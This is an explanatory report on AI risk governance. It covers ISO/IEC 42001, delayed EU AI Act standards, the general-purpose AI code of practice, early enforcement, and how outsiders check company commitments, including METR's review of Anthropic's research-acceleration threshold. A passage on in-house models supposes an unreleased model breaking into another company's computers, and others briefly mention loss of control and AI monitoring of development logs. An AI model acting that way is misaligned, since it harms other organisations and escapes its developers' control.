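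The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is of the second kind. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Clause 6.1 requires the organisation to set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. The organisation must then assess what each risk could do to itself, individuals and societies, estimate the likelihood where applicable, and compare the result with its criteria.

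Clause 6.1 is similar to the Seoul clause and leaves the same gap. Two AI companies that accept very different chances of a catastrophe can both satisfy clause 6.1 by applying their own criteria consistently.

A company gets its certificate from a certification body, not from ISO. The body's auditors read the company's criteria, interview staff and examine a sample of its risk assessments. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It is good evidence that the company has a working process and that somebody outside has looked at it, but it doesn't establish that the company's limits are strict, that its tests would detect a dangerous ability, or that any particular model is safe.

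The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for a cloud service may not cover a model still in development. A buyer or regulator should ask for the exact scope and for the "statement of applicability", which lists the safeguards the company uses and gives reasons for omitting any of the 38 in the standard's annex.

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under the standard, though its safety framework still doesn't state a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. The standard allows this because it doesn't require a company to publish its criteria or express them as numbers.

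The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in how they define "risk". ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so the possibility of a late product launch could count. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well in ISO's sense while paying too little attention to the people its system might hurt.

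CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a framework for governing, documenting and controlling an AI system over its life cycle. Because it is a management-system standard, a company could follow it and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates in a way the company's tests missed. Requirements for the systems themselves depend mostly on the other standards the European Commission requested.

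### How late standards delayed the law

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- the quality of datasets
- record keeping
- information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, meaning how to check that a system complies

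JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline, and a revised request moved it to August 2026, the month the first high-risk rules were due to apply. Even on the new schedule, companies would have had almost no time to adopt the standards.

By October 2025, the second deadline was also in doubt. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the national bodies responded positively to the draft. In that case, any comments would have to wait for the next edition. This saves months, but if a consumer group spots a serious flaw at the comment stage, the standard may gain legal effect before anyone fixes the flaw.

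EN 18286 went through a final vote anyway. An undated factsheet on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 under development. The figure of 18 overstates progress on the AI Act, because it includes technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

Meanwhile, the EU postponed the rules themselves through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give two main reasons: the standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

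| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A committee with no power to change the law helped delay it by a year or more. The European Commission had first proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. That would have spared companies from complying without guidance, but it would also have given any company that disliked the rules a reason to slow the committee down. The final law set fixed dates, which removes much of this incentive, but some standards may still be missing in December 2027.

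The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards fall short, though it told the Ombudsman it had no immediate plans to do so. In October 2026, it proposed clearer rules for using such specifications, firmer deadlines and a role for other standards organisations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission aims to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Four years is still a long time in AI, where Anthropic, for example, published nine versions of its safety framework in less than three.

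### Standards for the most capable models

None of the ten areas specifically covers general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT. The AI Act requires the Commission to request harmonised standards for these models too, "as applicable", but the Commission describes only standards for high-risk systems in its account of its current work. Until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, their makers can rely on the EU's code of practice.

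ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation, including companies that make the most capable models, but it has no clause on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. SC 42 has also been working on methods for testing AI systems, including red-teaming. A shared method would make companies' results easier to compare, even without an agreed pass mark.

NIST, the US standards institute, has covered the dangers of these models in more detail, but only in voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 applies to AI in general. A supplement on generative AI, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same month, NIST's AI Safety Institute released draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, and it released a second draft in January 2025. The guidelines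 advise developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure the risk and manage it before release, but they let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In January 2026, CAISI published draft practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests of language models. The following month, it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These projects could help two evaluators get the same result from the same model, but they don't determine which result should stop a release.

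### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Critics object that private bodies dominated by industry are making political decisions. The limit of 250 in the helmet standard, for example, partly reflects a judgement about how much protection is worth paying for. With AI, such judgements can affect people's rights as well as their safety. A clause on how often a hiring tool may wrongly reject people from one ethnic group is partly a decision about discrimination, and the people it affects will rarely be in the meetings where it is written.

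Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies. It complained to the European Ombudsman that July. The Commission replied that, in a survey by the committee's task group, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be roughly right, since a self-employed consultant might count as industry in one and as independent in the other. Outsiders can't easily check, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' employers and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them. The Commission says it doesn't have this information either.

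The Commission's main defence is that legislators can't write these clauses themselves. Translating a law into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and many of them work for companies that build AI. The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude those companies. Seven Commission officials are also registered as observers in JTC 21, though they can't vote or draft. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't meet the law's requirements, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one after citation.

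This is a good argument for including industry experts, but a weak one for concealing who employs them. The Commission doubts it can impose much more openness, since the standards bodies are private organisations. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, asked in April 2026 whether the Commission had legal means to do so. In November, the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration. But her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission to push for more transparency.

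The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled that the public should have access to finished standards. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which standards bodies were selling, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission takes the view that this applies only once the Official Journal has cited a standard. People can therefore ask the Commission for EN 18286 now, but the ruling doesn't entitle them to the minutes that would show who argued for which clause.

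Dividing the work between experts and an elected body could meet both sides' concerns. Experts should handle disagreements that more evidence could settle, and the elected body should decide those that would remain even after people had seen all the evidence. For the Seoul clause, a legislature could set the highest tolerable failure rate for safeguards against weapons advice, and a standards committee could specify how to measure that rate.

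The division is hard to maintain because the number of test attempts, which may seem like a detail for engineers, largely determines how much danger the rule allows. Suppose the legislature allows at most one failure in 1,000 attempts to get past a filter, and the committee passes any filter that blocks all 100 test attempts. A filter that fails on average once in 200 attempts, five times the limit, would still pass about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). If it had to block 3,000 attempts, it would almost never pass. A legislature that sets a maximum failure rate should therefore also specify what level of confidence the test must provide that a filter meets it.

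## Issuing codes of practice and official guidance

Makers of general-purpose AI models have no harmonised standard to follow yet, so the EU has issued a code of practice and other guidance, which are much quicker to produce. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU published the code eleven months later.

### One duty, from the statute to the company

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the vaguest. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". These include risks to public health, safety, fundamental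 rights and "society as a whole".

| Text | Key words | What it settles | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | Providers have a legal duty, with fines for breaking it | Which risks to assess, how, and how much risk is too much |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model" | Who counts as a provider after modifying someone else's model | What a provider has to do about the risks |
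| Code of practice, July 2025 | "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" | Four risks that every signatory must assess, and a procedure for judging them | Where the tiers lie |
| The company's framework | The company's own thresholds | Where the tiers lie | Whether the Commission will accept them |

The Commission's guidelines mostly settle who has the duty. Suppose a company further trains a model that somebody else trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the further training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company normally becomes a provider with its own duties. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

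The code's Safety and Security chapter explains how to carry out the duty. Its full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, uses "appropriate" dozens of times. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" as working best. What counts as appropriate for one company therefore depends partly on what other AI companies do, though a recital adds that signatories will often need to go further and adopt at least the state of the art.

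Some clauses are far more precise. A company must protect its models against outside attackers who have roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, several months to work and up to €1 million to spend. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten days.

The code also requires companies to name insiders among the attackers they protect against. Two months before the code appeared, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic signed the code, so it may have promised European officials a protection that its own policy no longer required. It could reply that the code requires protection against only some insiders.

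### When a risk is acceptable under the code

Measure 4.1 is the code's counterpart to the Seoul clause. For each main risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

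This is more specific than the Seoul text about which risks matter. Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most companies' own frameworks still left out manipulation in December 2025.

The code also requires companies to estimate how likely a harm is, which the Seoul clause does not mention, as well as how severe it would be. Companies may give these estimates in words. One of the code's examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", so two companies could both write "unlikely" and mean very different probabilities.

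The code also requires companies to leave an "appropriate" safety margin, because tests can miss what a model can do and safeguards can fail. It doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same result. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 60% of the tasks in a weapons test, and a new model completes 50%. A company that thinks better testing could add 15 points should treat the model as having reached the tier, but a company that allows only five points would not.

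The company still decides whether a risk is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to defend the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must give the office its unredacted framework and a report on each model. The report must justify in detail the decision to go ahead and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Officials can therefore challenge reasoning that the public may never see, since companies only have to publish summaries when these are needed to assess or mitigate the risks.

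Measure 4.2 has no exception for companies whose competitors are careless. But companies choose their own criteria, and a company could try to define a risk as acceptable if its model adds little to what rival models already make possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such moving baselines can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk keeps rising while each new model seems to add almost nothing. The AI Office could reject such criteria as inappropriate, but the text doesn't clearly rule them out.

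The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. There is little point in guarding a model if thieves can get a better one for free. But this exemption means that one company can end the security duties of many others by publishing a model more capable than theirs.

### How the code was drafted

The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. It received 427 submissions in a first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters.

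| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with performance indicators for each measure |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them for models with systemic risk |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, with 10 commitments on safety and security |

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that feedback on the second draft led to "substantial changes". Some of the later cuts came from merging commitments and did not weaken the text. But the third draft's separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers became only an example of a "healthy risk culture" in the final version. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, also noted that the final text had "stripped back"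 the detail on what a company's framework should contain and relied more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping companies would reach a consensus themselves.

Successive drafts of the code weakened its treatment of discrimination, and the final version partly restored it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third made it optional for companies to consider. In the final version, companies must consider discrimination, privacy and democratic processes when they look for further systemic risks, but they can conclude that none of these qualifies.

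Industry lobbyists objected to giving outside evaluators extensive access to models and wanted the code to accept alternatives such as bug bounties. The final text still requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

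### Who signed, and what difference it makes

By August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

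Meta still has to obey the Act, and it can expect more requests for information than a signatory. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine if the company has kept its commitments under the code. But signing doesn't rule out penalties. The code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

The code may also affect companies that refuse to sign it. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the code informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives they propose. If Meta offers its own method for judging biological risk, an official will probably start by comparing it with the code.

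### Reading Commitment 8

Even a company that wants to follow the code has to work out what its clauses mean. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. On 28 October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's digital department released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret that commitment. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, identified there as the part most in need of clarification.

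Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities. The code presumes that a company has complied if it assigns them in the following way, as appropriate for its risks:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work.
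- An internal auditor or similar person assures the board that the system is adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

The report applies three common methods of legal interpretation. A literal reading starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, a systematic reading draws on the surrounding text and related law, and a teleological reading is based on the clause's purpose.

A hypothetical case shows why the method matters. The executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible for" research or product development. Suppose a company's chief risk officer runs neither, but the head of research sets her bonus. The arrangement satisfies the literal wording. The surrounding text weighs against it, because Measure 8.3 lists "sufficient independence" for risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. The clause's purpose also weighs against it, because the rule separates the two jobs so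 that somebody can object to a dangerous but profitable model, and she could lose money by objecting.

The report also considers two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means that a duty shouldn't demand more than its aim requires, which could justify a simpler arrangement at a small company. *Effet utile*, or practical effectiveness, means preferring a reading that makes a rule work to one that leaves it without effect. In the example, it would support asking who controls the risk officer's pay as well as what her job title is.

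The report compares the measures with best practices in other safety-critical industries. Banks, for instance, commonly separate the staff who take risks from those who monitor the risks and those who audit the whole arrangement. AI companies don't need a new theory of auditing, so it makes sense to borrow from banks, but they will still lack the record of past losses that banks rely on.

The report ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Such a checklist should include questions about what people actually do. A company can appoint a chief risk officer merely as symbolic compliance, so the checklist should also cover when that officer last delayed a release and what happened next.

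The report's authority is unclear. Signatories agreed that the code is to be interpreted in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". If the report counts as such guidance, companies that signed in 2025 accepted interpretations that had not yet been written. If it is only a study, a company can disagree with it, though it would be wise to prepare its reasons. The Commission could clarify this by stating on the cover of each document whether officials will apply it.

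The AI Office has also clarified the code through workshops. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on one about who qualifies as an independent evaluator. Much remains open, however. For example, GovAI found that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and it made nine recommendations.

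### The first use of the Commission's powers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main powers as demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the rules, or just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

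The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to give its AI safety unit 100 staff. A few days before the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36. The experts had assumed that the duties on systemic risk would apply to between five and fifteen companies, so 36 staff would mean roughly two to seven for each company. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or narrows the group another way, the 36 staff would then have to read the reports on all of those models.

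Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026 and that providers with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* confirmed the requests two days later in an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

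The code is fairly detailed on these subjects, so officials can compare a company's answer with the text. In the interview, Virkkunen didn't mention how companies decide which risks are acceptable, a subject the code covers in much less detail.

Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the safety questions, but Euronews reported in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that the Commission had found their voluntary disclosures about recent hacking incidents insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to these incidents.

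Part of the uncertainty concerns models that a company uses but hasn't released. A recital in the Act excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume an in-house model is outside the law. An unreleased model that breaks into another company's computers would test the exclusion, because its effects are no longer internal. Clearer guidelines could settle much of this before a court has to rule on it.

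### Guidance that no legislature voted on

The European Parliament and the EU's member states voted for the AI Act, but not for the code. Neither had originally proposed codes of practice. Negotiators added them in closed talks, apparently prompted by a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation". The experts who then wrote the code made choices that a legislature might have wanted to make. For example, they decided that manipulation belonged on the main list of risks and discrimination did not, and that a company should be able to withstand a €1 million attack.

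A company may reject the code, but it then has to persuade the same officials who helped to organise the drafting that it complies with the Act by other means. Article 56 of the Act also allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU (Springlex, 2024). That would require a procedure involving a committee of national representatives, but not a vote in Parliament. General validity could leave companies with no realistic alternative to a code that began as voluntary.

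The case for guidance is that almost everyone would be worse off without it. Without the code, a company would have to guess what "assess and mitigate" requires and could be fined for guessing wrong. Large companies could hire lawyers to interpret the phrase, but smaller ones would struggle. AI companies can't complain about a lack of fair warning as strongly as Wyndham did, because the Commission published its guidance a year before it could fine anyone. Parliament also voted for an Act that provides for codes, and amending the law whenever testing methods change would take far too long.

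This argument seems strong enough for procedures, such as how quickly to report an incident, because guessing wastes effort, most of the answers are uncontroversial, and officials can correct a mistake in the next edition. It is weaker for deciding how much danger the public should accept. The code mostly leaves that decision to companies, so the AI Office may end up making it when choosing which companies' criteria to challenge. Martino Lena argues that the Office is already enforcing definitions it has little power over, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them.

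The AI Office could similarly publish its own reasons whenever it accepts or rejects a company's criteria for acceptable risk, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. Other companies would have to guess less, and members of Parliament could see the policy taking shape while they still had time to change it.

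## Checking whether a commitment has been kept

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from AI companies. Researchers, journalists and customers can't, so when they want to know whether a company has kept a promise, they rely on what it publishes and whatever else it agrees to show them. They can work in five steps:

1. Fix the wording that was in force on the date in question.
2. List what would count as a breach, before looking at the evidence.
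3. Gather the public evidence and save copies of it.
4. Ask the company for access to whatever the public evidence can't settle.
5. Record what stayed hidden, and why.

The first step, working out which models a commitment covers, is easy to get wrong. The commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then released, but the version that eight more companies signed that September covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company well behind the leaders might have had no models in scope under the July wording and several under the September wording.

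The table applies the second step to the Seoul clause on thresholds.

| Possible breach | Evidence needed | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The company published no thresholds by the deadline | Its website on that date | Anyone |
| Nobody could tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds | The wording of its framework | Anyone, though readers may disagree |
| The company didn't check a model against its thresholds | Test records | Mostly the company |
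| The company released a model whose risks it considered intolerable | Records of the decision | The company |

An outsider can confirm the first breach in an afternoon. The last breach is far more serious, but outsiders may never learn of it unless the company gives someone access or an employee speaks out.

Checking whether a commitment has been kept also makes it more specific, because the checker has to decide what the commitment requires. METR, for example, counted xAI as having thresholds even though the company said only that it "may utilize" them. A stricter checker could have excluded xAI on the same evidence by reading the Seoul clause as requiring thresholds that bind the company.

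### Scoring the White House commitments

The 2023 White House commitments had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. They answered the questions for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and question and agreed on 363 (76%). Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main cause of their disagreements, which the whole team then discussed and settled.

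OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). These six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum. The average across all 16 companies was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Main reason |
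|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

A zero meant the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had done nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. But at least one company had published enough to pass each question on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

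The score for the commitment to "protecting children" depended heavily on the researchers' interpretation. They gave Meta the point because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. Their policy was to credit constructive steps even if a company also did things that worked against the commitment. A checker who weighed Meta's work with those organisations against the effects of its encryption could have denied it the point.

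Companies have since written more about security, and in almost every safety framework METR studied, the company promises to protect model weights. But checking whether the protection works requires access to the company.

### What a checker can learn from inside

A checker with access can assess whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

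METR published its original review alongside an updated one written in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections. This is good practice because readers can see what Anthropic got wrong before METR pointed it out.

### Whether Anthropic had doubled its pace

In autumn 2026, people who had read much of the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The wording in force was version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The dispute was about the other, which has three conditions:

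- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The baseline is progress without significant help from AI, and the fastest earlier rate counts only if it lasted at least three generations of models.
- It must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to, say, more staff or more computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

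Readers of version 3.0 had pointed out that its wording could also refer to doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out this reading in version 3.1 and described the change as minor, but the two readings set very different thresholds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double overall progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model the required speed-up is the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas would also run out sooner, which raises the figure further. If she is roughly right, Anthropic would have crossed a threshold based on productivity much earlier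 than one based on overall progress.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. According to Zinner, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

METR also read the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. This is less than 2, but few readers of the public version would have guessed how close it was, and METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. A slight change to the baseline can erase such a small gap. If Anthropic's models now gain 19.7 points a year on some index, that is less than double an earlier rate of 10 points but more than double a rate of 9.8.

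METR therefore thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models at that time was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed it by then. Under version 2.2 of the policy, this uncertainty would probably have been enough to make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

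METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

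The main public evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depended on access to models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

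Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still be unsure.

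Anthropic kept revising the prospectus for its planned share sale. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who checked only those would have missed it.

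A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

| Who | Conclusion | Words that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | The acceleration is less than twofold | "Double", read strictly |
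| METR, 5 November | Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by 15 July | "Double", when the private figures implied 1.97 |
| Cotra, 6 November | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already | "Double", read as about double, and "plausible" |
| Anthropic, 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold | "Expect" |

Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the redacted material. Her reading is the most natural one for an early warning, because nobody can measure the pace of research to within a few percent, and a company that waits until the measurement is clearly 2 will usually find out too late.

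The word "expect" helps with this problem, because test results show how fast research was going months ago. But it makes the threshold harder to check. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen. A company could make its expectations checkable by giving a dated forecast to an independent evaluator, who would publish it once it was no longer commercially sensitive. Outsiders could then judge whether those expectations had been reasonable.

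Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plans at this point include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and complete logs of its AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company was still "evaluating the implications" on 10 November.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company to change or ignore such a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold applies. On that view, it matters less whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2. But he also argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because companies rushing to release a model will find excuses. An outsider can check whether a company followed its policy much more easily than whether its judgement was good.

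### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Several new arrangements would make checks from inside AI companies more common. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with "employee-like access". Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators, and Amodei wants legislation to include the idea.

California is building a system of outside checks that doesn't depend on invitations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws that the governor has ordered state agencies to fast-track. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency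 and integrity. In November 2026, the state also published recommendations to require independent testing during training, development and deployment, against standards set by the state instead of the companies.

The independence of these arrangements will depend on their terms. METR took no payment for its November study, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, meaning free use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has some reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it isn't paid. The governor's announcement doesn't address who will pay California's verifiers. The state could charge developers a fee and pay the verifiers itself, so that no verifier depends on a particular client.

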